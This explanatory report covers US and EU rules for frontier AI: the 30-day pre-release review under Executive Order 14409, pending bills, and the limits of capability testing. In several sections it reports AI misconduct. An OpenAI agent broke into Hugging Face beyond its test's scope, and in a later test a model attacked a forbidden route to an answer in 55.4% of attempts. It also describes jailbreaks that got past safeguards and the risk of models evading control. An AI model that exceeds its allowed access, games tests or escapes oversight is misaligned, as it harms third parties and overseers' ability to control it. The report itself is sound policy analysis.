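# Regulating systemic risk from frontier AI: testing windows before release and binding rules on training and deployment

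## Frontier models, systemic risk and the two kinds of rule

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models by running a learning algorithm over very large amounts of text, code and images, on thousands of specialised chips, often for months. They can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step.

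Lawmakers who want to regulate these models without regulating other software need a way to identify them, and several have chosen the amount of computation used in training. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 operations (individual arithmetic calculations). California and New York state laws use the same figure, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

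Governments have two main ways to deal with the dangers of such models. One is a testing window, a fixed period before release in which a government or its agents may examine the model. The other is a set of standing rules on how developers train, use, release and withdraw their models. On 2 June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which orders federal agencies to design a voluntary testing window. Several bills in Congress would set standing rules, but none had become law by early December 2026. The European Union already has standing rules in its AI Act.

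### The life of a model

The first training run is a long computation that sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers then fine-tune the model on narrower material and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt, so that successful behaviour becomes more common.

The developer's staff then use the model internally to write code, run experiments or help build its successor, and they test it. People outside the company may not know at this stage that the model exists. The company may next give it to a few selected partners, such as firms that look for security holes in important software, and later to the public. Public release usually means a service that runs on the developer's computers. Some companies instead publish the weights for anyone to download, known as open weights,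 and cannot get them back afterwards. The developer keeps changing the model after release by adding tools or training it further. The stages also overlap, since staff can use an early version while training continues.

Executive Order 14409 and the FRONTIER Act, in the form its sponsors introduced, touch these stages at different points:

| Stage | Testing window (the order) | Standing rules (the bill) |
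|---|---|---|
| First training run | None | The company becomes a "frontier developer" once it starts a run above the threshold |
| Further training | None, though a developer may ask whether a model in development qualifies for review | The extra computation counts towards the threshold |
| Internal use | Up to 30 days of government access, before release to partners | Large developers need a published procedure for deciding whether to use the model internally |
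| Release to selected partners | The window has closed; officials may help to choose the partners | Counts as deployment, unless the partners mainly develop or evaluate the model |
| Public release | None | The developer publishes a report on capabilities and risks |
| Later modification | No provision | A substantial change calls for a new report |

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, internal use or deployment in an emergency, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

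The window opens late in this sequence. By the time officials receive the model, its main training is normally over and the developer's staff may have worked with it for weeks. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that broad release typically follows the partner phase, so the delay before public release can exceed thirty days.

Statutes differ on when "release" begins. The FRONTIER Act defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A developer that lends a model to a government tester has therefore not deployed it. The EU AI Act uses the term "placing on the market", which *Article 3* defines as first making a model available on the Union market, whether for payment or free of charge. The same article excludes models used for research, development or prototyping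 before they are placed on the market from its definition of a general-purpose AI model. This definition does not determine what duties the EU Act imposes or how far they reach back into development.

There is also no clear line between rules on training and rules on deployment. A law on how companies offer chatbots to the public is fairly clearly about deployment. The Future of Privacy Forum gives a harder example, a law that forces a company to change how it trains, tests or designs a model before release. Such a law is harder to classify because it applies at one stage but changes what happens at another.

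### Systemic risk and catastrophic risk

"Systemic risk" is the European term, defined in point 65 of Article 3. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the model's developer through the firms that build products on the model to the people who use those products.

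This definition sets no minimum death toll or financial loss, and it does not require the harm to happen all at once. The bar also rises over time, because the comparison is always with the most advanced models, which keep improving.

American bills use a narrower term, "catastrophic risk". In section 2 of the FRONTIER Act it means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must have done at least one of the following:

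- given help, of a kind not publicly available, with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The term also excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form outside such models, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from harm that the model did together with other software if the model did not contribute materially.

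The two definitions differ widely. Both clearly cover the risk that a model gives a terrorist group the missing step for a pathogen and 200 people die. But suppose that thousands of employers screen job applicants with products built on one frontier model, and the model marks down applicants from one ethnic group. A European regulator could argue that this is a systemic risk, since it affects fundamental rights and spreads through the value chain. It is not a catastrophic risk under the bill, however many people lose work, largely because the bill requires a "single incident". Ten separate attacks with 40 deaths each would kill 400 people, but none would meet the bill's threshold of 50. The bill's definition of property also excludes any fall in the value of shares, so a stock-market crash would not count on the basis of share losses alone.

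Obernolte and Trahan added the single-incident requirement to their definition between June and July. Their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, did not include it, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted at the time, but the state laws and the bill they later introduced did.

### Misuse, loss of control and slow change

The following three headings group the dangers by how they arise. Neither legal text uses these headings, but most clauses in the two texts fit under one.

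Misuse of a capability is the easiest risk to picture. A person sets out to do harm, and the model supplies knowledge or skill that the person lacked. The danger comes from what the model can do, so testers can check for it by asking the model to perform the harmful task under controlled conditions. The federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), already does this under voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), those evaluations cover subjects including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

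Loss of control means that a model acts against the wishes of its developer or user, who cannot promptly stop it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The breach began during an internal test that prompted models to pursue advanced hacking, and it involved an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The case does not fit neatly under one heading, because OpenAI's staff had asked for hacking but not for an attack on another company. The FRONTIER Act's clause on unsupervised cyberattacks has the same ambiguity, since it would cover both an agent that a criminal launched and left running and one that nobody had told to attack.

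Many separate uses of AI, each lawful and perhaps useful, can together cause slow, harmful change across society, such as large job losses or a whole economy's dependence on a handful of models. Such change has no single culprit or date. The European definition can cover it because it refers to society as a whole, but the American one cannot because it requires a single incident. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft addressed job losses outside the frontier-model rules, by requiring employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor.

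### When a rule applies and whether it binds

Testing windows and training rules can each be voluntary or compulsory. When a rule applies and whether it is binding are often confused in this debate. People tend to assume that testing windows are voluntary and training rules compulsory, mostly because the best-known American examples are.

Executive Order 14409 is a voluntary rule that applies just before release. It states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance requirement.

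A review before release could also be compulsory. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a National AI Charter Act under which high-risk systems would need federal approval before release, after their makers had demonstrated safety in isolated government testing facilities. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes the proposal as a legislative framework that she has not yet introduced as a bill. The approval step by itself is a mandatory testing window, though the proposal also includes duties that continue well after release, such as quarterly safety certifications by executives.

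California's SB 53 binds large developers across much of a model's life. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that covers decisions about both internal use and deployment, and they must report critical safety incidents to the state.

The same commitment can be voluntary. A company below California's revenue threshold might publish a similar framework and follow it throughout the life of its models, starting with the first training run, but it could withdraw the commitment at any time. Representative Sara Jacobs had this weakness in mind when she complained that "the companies write their own rules" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

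Keeping the questions apart matters because a binding rule can still apply at the wrong time. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast observed that the bill covers only systems a company offers to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing. On that account, the Hugging Face breach would meet neither condition.

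### What the two sides dispute

The case for a short review assumes that the serious dangers are mainly capabilities for cyberattack or weapons work, which specialists with access to classified knowledge can look for in a finished model. A few weeks may be enough for this, and the developer stays free to decide how to build the model and when to release it. The White House adds a second argument in the order's opening section, where it credits American leadership in AI to a refusal to burden the industry with regulation and says that rapid deployment of the best technology is itself a defence. Supporters can also point to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), which notes that no incident in the laboratories' recent disclosures had caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. This is weak evidence about rare events, especially for models more capable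 than those in the disclosures.

Even a short review can delay a model's release, and people in the industry have argued over how long it should last. An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Advocates of standing duties think that reviewing a finished model misses much of the risk. Some dangers arise while a company trains a model or uses it internally, before any testing window opens. Others come from later modifications or build up over years of use. A developer with something to hide can also decline a voluntary review. Jacobs and her co-sponsors, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, want federal safety requirements with civil penalties, so that safety "never depends on a company's promise". Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent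 verification of AI, welcomed the FRONTIER Act but asked for more tools to act "upstream", so that officials could press a company to fix gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, also gave the best practical objection to detailed standing rules, which is that the technology is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. He proposes licensing competing outside verifiers and letting them revise their methods.

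Much of the disagreement is therefore about when serious risks appear, which testing and experience could partly settle. If most show up in a finished model within a few weeks, standing duties add cost for little extra safety. If many appear earlier or later, a testing window will miss them however well it is designed.

Some proposals don't fit exactly into either kind of rule. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with compulsory testing, incident reporting and outside review, but the government could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, D.C. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further. It would prohibit the release of superintelligent systems and pause advanced development until Congress set up a safety agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation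 In The New Congress* (2026).

Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, and the bills are already changing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

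## How a thirty-day review before release works

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 describes the American testing window in less than a page. It gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to work out the details. They met the deadline, but the White House chose not to publish the result, so outsiders have had to rely mainly on the order's text.

### The steps of a review

A review starts by measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The order does not define the phrase, but it presumably covers finding flaws in software and breaking in through them. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead a group that must build a classified set of benchmarks, which are standard tasks for comparing models. The group also sets the level of capability above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Because only cyber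 capability counts, the review would not apply to a model that hacks poorly but could guide someone through making a nerve agent.

The director of the NSA then decides whether a model is above the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The NSA gathers foreign intelligence and defends the government's most sensitive networks, so its staff know how real attacks work. A developer can ask for a decision while its model is still under development. Agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", and section 5 of the order gives companies no right they could enforce in court.

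If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The order calls for protections against leaks, theft and misuse by insiders, but it does not specify what "access" means. Officials would learn less from typing questions into the finished product than from inspecting the weights or using a version without the safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, says that participating companies may face closer questions about their models' design, training data and internal safety tests. It also warns that a federal store of such details could attract hackers.

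Finally, the government and the developer together choose "trusted partners" to get the model early, so that organisations that run important systems can look for holes in their own defences. Another part of the order, on access to cyber defence tools, lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of the operators it is meant for.

The 30 days run before release to these partners, not before release to the public. If a developer plans to give its partners a model on 1 March, government access would begin on 30 January at the earliest. If the partners then use the model for six weeks, the public would get it on 12 April, 72 days after officials first saw it. The order does not specify how long the partner phase lasts, or when the 30 days would start for a developer that releases straight to the public.

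Under the order, this process does not end with a decision to approve or reject the model. Section 3(c) disclaims any licensing or preclearance requirement for the development, publication, release or distribution of models. If testers find that a model can break into the control systems of a power station, they can tell the developer and warn the station's operator, but the order gives them no power to stop the release.

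The review is voluntary, but companies may not feel free to refuse it. Michelle De Mooy, a consultant on AI governance, argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (2026) that the process ran informally in its first eight weeks, relying on government pressure and the companies' likely calculation that resisting would be worse for them than complying. She points to the government's use of export controls that summer to force Anthropic to shut off its frontier models for 19 days. The Congressional Research Service lists refusal by a major developer first among three gaps in the scheme. The other two are a definition of covered models that is too narrow and a review that is too short to find the risks.

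### Ninety, thirty or fourteen days

In early May, news reports suggested that the administration was considering a compulsory review in response to the advanced hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model. The draft order that reached President Trump later that month made the review voluntary but allowed the government up to 90 days with a model.

Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand. LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* cites Politico's reporting that he had just spoken with David Sacks, a technology investor who had been the White House's AI adviser until March. Politico's anonymous sources described three camps in the administration. Sacks wanted as little restraint on the industry as possible. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter limits on models such as Mythos, because foreign adversaries might turn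 them into weapons. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies to give the government a voluntary first look. The order Trump signed on 2 June is close to their position.

The signed order set a 30-day review, down from 90 days in the draft but longer than the 14 that some in the industry had wanted. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance who is now at the lobbying firm BGR, called the cut a minor win for the industry. He thought that Sacks had won the delay but lost the larger fight, since the rest of the text hardly changed. The government would still define which models are covered and have a say in who gets them early. Cooksey added that the industry still feared a voluntary scheme would become compulsory.

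Neither BGR nor LaCasse reports a technical reason for any of the three numbers. Thirty days looks like the result of negotiation, and no public evidence suggests that anyone first worked out how long a thorough test takes or how long a hospital needs to repair its systems. The companies seemed content with it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the order "gets the balance right", and Anthropic called it an important step.

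### The Commerce Department's agreements

A separate arrangement for testing models before release was already in place. On 5 May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, access to their unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with the center since 2024, renegotiated their agreements at the same time. Meta is not among these five companies, although Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes them as every major American frontier laboratory. Meta later signed the White House's September accord on AI safety along with several of the five.

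CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then, some of them on unreleased models. The Congressional Research Service notes that the original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave the government access both before and after public release. The order's window, however, does not reopen when a developer changes its model.

The center's position is weak because no statute establishes it, so a president could close it or change its job without asking Congress. This spring the administration pushed out a new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. The Washington Post reported that officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. De Mooy writes that the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments a few days after Trump signed the June order. The discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released that same week would have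 put the center into law and authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

It was unclear in May how the agreements would fit with a review under an executive order, and the order does not settle the question. It requires the lead agencies to consult the Secretary of Commerce, among other officials, but gives the decisive judgement to the NSA. A developer could therefore end up showing the same model to both CAISI, which tests for hacking and pathogen risks, and the NSA, which tests only for hacking.

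### The argument over secrecy

The White House announced in early August that the framework was ready. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had read it or when companies would start using it. The White House had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the public still had not seen it.

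By then more than 25 organisations from the left and the right, led by the advocacy groups Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, had written to the White House to ask for publication. Their complaint is partly about competition. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, officials had previewed the framework to selected technology companies and had generally left out smaller firms and developers of open models. A company that knows the threshold can plan for a review during training and schedule its release around the 30 days, while a rival may not learn the threshold until a week before launch.

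How much this hurts small firms depends on whom the review covers. Politico's sources said it would apply only to American developers' top products and exempt cheaper software. If so, most small developers will never face a review and lose little by not knowing its terms. But small firms could still lose as users of the models. De Mooy wrote in August that about 100 organisations had early access to the newest models, and that nobody had published the criteria for joining them. A small security firm outside that group has to compete with firms that already have the better tool, and it has no way to apply for access.

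The best-known reply came from a Semafor columnist, who granted that secret testing does not inspire confidence and that nobody would accept it for medicines or cars. But he thought the review was mainly useful for giving the government a head start in understanding new models, including what they could do for American cyber offence and defence. He thought a government would want to keep such knowledge private anyway. He also doubted that there was much to hide yet, because no one knows how to certify a model as safe.

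The reply justifies keeping the benchmarks secret, but not the rest of the framework. A published list of hacking tasks would show adversaries what the NSA thinks a model can do, and developers could train their models to do badly on those tasks. But attackers gain nothing from knowing when the 30 days begin, whether officials can extend them, or how a developer can appeal. De Mooy accepts that the government should review powerful models and that it can classify its methods. She wants it to publish the procedure: the kinds of capability that trigger a review, a fixed maximum length, written reasons for each decision, and yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed and with what result.

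De Mooy's precedent is export control. For decades the American government published the key length above which encryption software needed a licence, while keeping its code-breaking methods secret. The comparison is imperfect because hacking ability, unlike key length, is not a simple number that anyone can check. The nearest equivalent for AI is training computation, but De Mooy herself points out that developers can deliberately stay under a computation threshold or gain new capabilities through cheap further training. She would use the threshold only as a first screen to tell developers whether to expect a review, followed by secret tests. That seems workable, and it would remove most of the large companies' current advantage.

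### What changed in the autumn

In late September the order of testing became a diplomatic problem. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that the administration wanted to examine new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before Britain's AI Security Institute did. The institute, a government body, had been testing such models before release under voluntary agreements with the developers. The stated reason was to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The sequence is the same as in the June order, with an allied government among the partners that have to wait.

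Reuters wrote that the White House had "asked" the companies to hold their models back, while Bloomberg wrote that it had "told" them to. The difference should matter a great deal under a voluntary scheme, but it is hard to say how much it mattered to the companies, given what had happened to Anthropic in the summer.

The administration reversed course within about three weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give the British institute early access, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that the institute was already testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* adds that in September the institute had said that no organisation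 outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Asked whether the new arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

A second government laboratory can improve testing by catching what the first one misses. It also gives outsiders some check on an American process they cannot see.

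At home the administration added new commitments without making the review compulsory. On 29 September six companies signed a one-page White House accord, agreeing to internal controls, audits and outside evaluation. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes this as a move in the opposite direction from June, towards what the president called "self-policing". The companies, rather than the government, would arrange most of the scrutiny. Ten days later, however, Trump's new AI task force took what seems a less voluntary approach, saying that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

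Officials met the accord's signatories on 3 December, and the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These controls are supposed to cover a model's whole life, including training, which the June order does not cover. But each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and the accord sets no penalty for breaking it.

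### Two ways to make the review compulsory

Two bills in Congress would legally require a review before release, but their approaches differ so much that "mandatory testing" is a poor name for both.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, developers of covered models would have to give the NSA access before first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to provide information on training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension, to judge whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could then generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. If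 the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

U.S. Senator Josh Hawley's older bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers of advanced systems to take part. The department could ask for a model's code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy a system without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million for each day of violation. "Deploy" covers any access outside the developer's custody, including publishing the weights, so giving the model to a few trusted partners would count.

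| | Executive Order 14409 | American AI Security Act | S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Main agency | NSA | NSA | Department of Energy |
| Dangers tested | Cyber | Cyber; chemical, biological and radiological weapons | Broad, including weapons, self-replication and deception of operators |
| Length of review | Up to 30 days | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | No limit stated |
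| Effect on release | None | Developer must generally follow the NSA's recommendations | No release without participation |
| If the government is late | Developer may proceed | Developer may proceed | Not addressed |

S. 2938 sets no standard that a model has to pass, though it looks like the harsher of the two bills because it carries large fines and requires developers to provide the weights. The department tests the model, sends the developer a formal report and recommends ways to contain the risks. A developer that cooperated fully and received an alarming report could apparently release the model the next day. The programme's main purpose is to gather evidence for Congress. Within 360 days the department would have to propose a permanent system of oversight, and the options it must develop for superintelligence include nationalisation. The Gottheimer bill is less ambitious, but it gives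 the testers' findings some force.

The bills also differ on what happens when the government is slow to finish a review. Under the American AI Security Act, the delay can't exceed 60 days for a given version of a model, and De Mooy's list of what a fair review needs also includes release by default when time runs out. An overworked agency would therefore let models through unexamined. If four developers submit models in the same month and the NSA has staff to review two, the other two would be released without review. S. 2938 is unclear on this point. If "participate" means handing over the material, a slow department wouldn't delay a release, but if it means waiting for the tests to finish, the department could block a release indefinitely without having to explain what was wrong with the model.

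Gottheimer argues that private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. His point about clearances is good, since a tester who doesn't know how a real weapon works cannot tell whether a model's instructions for building it are correct. But capacity is as much a problem for the government as for anyone else. When he announced the bill in September, he said it was not about stopping AI, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, and a 60-day cap is consistent with that.

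Neither bill is likely to pass in its present form. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and any bill that has not passed lapses when the current Congress ends in early January. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the next Congress, where Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Fifty-six Senate votes is still four short of the 60 that most bills need to overcome a filibuster, and the president has dismissed calls for binding safety requirements.

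### What the delay buys

A review gives officials information about a model. Even if the testers learn nothing, the delay is useful because it gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers get the model.

Finding a flaw in software used to take scarce skill. If a new model can find flaws cheaply, both attackers and defenders can start looking on the day of its release. Attackers then have the advantage, because exploiting a flaw can take hours, while fixing it can take weeks. The software's owner has to confirm the flaw, write a patch (a correction to the software), test it and install it on every affected machine. If defenders get the model first, they can fix some of the flaws before attackers start looking.

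A simple calculation shows how much this might help. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model can find 1,000 flaws in the software that hospitals, banks and utilities use, and that defenders fix 20% of the remaining flaws every 30 days. After *t* days, 1,000 × 0.8^(*t*/30) flaws remain. The last column of the table gives the chance that an attacker gets in through at least one of them, assuming the attacker has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding and exploiting each flaw, independently of the others.

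| Head start for defenders | Flaws left | Chance of at least one successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 63% |
| 14 days | 901 | 59% |
| 30 days | 800 | 55% |
| 60 days | 640 | 47% |
| 90 days | 512 | 40% |

On these assumptions, the cut from 90 days to 30 left 288 more flaws unfixed, and a further cut to 14 would have left another 101. Each extra month of review fixes fewer flaws than the one before, because it fixes a fifth of those that remain. Even a 90-day review leaves more than half of the flaws unfixed.

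The last column depends heavily on the attacker's skill. If the chance per flaw is one in a hundred instead of one in a thousand, the attacker gets in more than 99% of the time, with or without a 90-day head start for defenders. Fixing flaws still reduces the total number of successful attacks, and the calculation ignores that sensible defenders fix the worst flaws first. But a 30-day delay does little to stop a determined attacker who needs only one way in.

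A more awkward problem with applying these figures to the order is that hospitals and banks do not have the model during the government's 30 days. In the earlier example, the government gets access on 30 January, partners get it on 1 March and the public release is on 12 April, so the partners have a 42-day head start. If they fixed 20% of the remaining flaws each month, they would reduce 1,000 flaws to about 732 by the release. If the government passed on what it found from the first day, they would have 72 days and could reduce the number to about 585.

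Section 2(d) of the order does create a body that could do this, a clearinghouse under the Treasury in which agencies and companies coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and distribute patches. However, section 3 does not require the NSA to tell the clearinghouse about any flaws it finds during a review. The NSA has a reason to withhold some, because an unpatched flaw in widely used software is valuable to an intelligence agency. The clearinghouse's funding is also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for it in the 2027 budget.

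The result depends most on the assumed rate of 20%, which will vary a lot between organisations. A large bank can patch its servers in days, but a rural hospital may depend on an outside contractor and on medical devices whose maker has gone out of business. A good estimate would need records from organisations that had early access to a powerful model, such as the partners to which Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview. It would have to count the flaws confirmed, the flaws fixed and the days between confirmation and fix.

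Two British government pilot projects used frontier models to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Some may be false alarms, and Narayan did not say how many the government had fixed. He said officials were working to patch them faster, which suggests that fixing vulnerabilities is at least as much of a bottleneck as finding them. If so, funding the people who install patches would do as much good as a longer review window. US Senate appropriators proposed in November to give CISA about $2.68 billion for 2027, about $77 million more than the year before, and to set aside at least $5 million for testing and assessing civilian agencies' defences with AI.

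The defenders' head start also ends when anyone else offers the same capability. While a reviewed model is held for 30 days, a foreign company could publish the weights of one that is just as good at hacking, and attackers would use that one. A long window is therefore most useful when the reviewed model is far ahead of its rivals. When several developers have similarly capable models, the head start may last only a week or two, even if the order allows a longer review.

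A thirty-day review helps only if there is something useful to do in that time. Ordinary software flaws are the best case, because defenders can fix many of them in a month. The delay would barely help with a weakness in a common encryption method, because every system that relies on the method would need a replacement, and that can take years. At the meeting on 3 December, officials and companies repeated the government's view that recent AI discoveries in cryptography pose no "immediate and widespread threat".

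For some dangers the monthly rate of repair is close to zero. Suppose a model can teach a competent student to make a dangerous pathogen. Nobody can develop, approve and distribute a vaccine in 30 days, and hospitals will be about as vulnerable after the window as before it. With a repair rate of zero, the formula gives 1,000 × 1^(*t*/30), which is 1,000 for any value of *t*. The delay postpones both the danger and the model's benefits by a month. Similarly, a model that tends to evade its operators' control will still have that tendency after a month on a government server unless the developer retrains it in that time. Against dangers like these, a review can help only if the testers notice the problem and the developer then changes the model or its release plans.

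## What thirty days of testing can establish

Testers may find out within days whether a model can break into a company's network, but a month may be too short to find out whether it would ever do so without being asked, no matter how many copies of the model they run.

### Capabilities, safeguards and tendencies

A capability is something a model can do when someone tries hard to make it do so. To measure one, testers give the model a task and suitable tools, switch off the filters that normally block dangerous work, and count how often it succeeds. In cybersecurity, the smaller tasks are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a system and find a hidden string of characters. The larger ones take place on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model must attack from start to finish.

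Safeguards are meant to keep users from reaching a model's dangerous capabilities. They include training the model to refuse certain requests and running separate filters over its inputs and outputs. Testers attack these safeguards by looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to break its safety rules. Testers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) needed minutes to find a general-purpose jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in a later one, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

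A tendency is what a model does when nobody has asked it to do harm. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test that gives a model extremely hard hacking problems and leaves a second, forbidden route to an answer in the surrounding test equipment. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's July model, made a substantial attack on the forbidden route in 55.4% of attempts. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety document.

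Different threats call for different tests. A spy who steals a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing requests, so its capabilities matter most. If the threat is a criminal with an ordinary account, the safeguards matter as much as the capabilities. When a company gives a model access to its computers and leaves it to work overnight, the main worry is what the model tends to do. Under Executive Order 14409, cyber capability alone determines which models are covered, and capability is easier to test in a month than safeguards or tendencies.

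### Why a success proves more than a failure

If a model completes a dangerous task once under fair conditions, it can do the task. If it fails, the testers may have given it too little time, poor tools or too few attempts, or the model may have held back.

In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. The model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. AISI warned that this failure did not show that factories and power stations were safe from the model, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office computers before it reached the industrial equipment.

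A newer version of the same model soon completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Ten attempts are so few that a model with a 10% success rate would fail all of them about 35% of the time (0.9^10 = 0.35), and testers could easily record it as incapable. Results also depend on the token budget. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit.

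AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with no deliberate way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A model with a success rate below 78% would succeed in all 12 attempts less than 5% of the time, so luck is unlikely to explain GPT-6.2 Astra's result.

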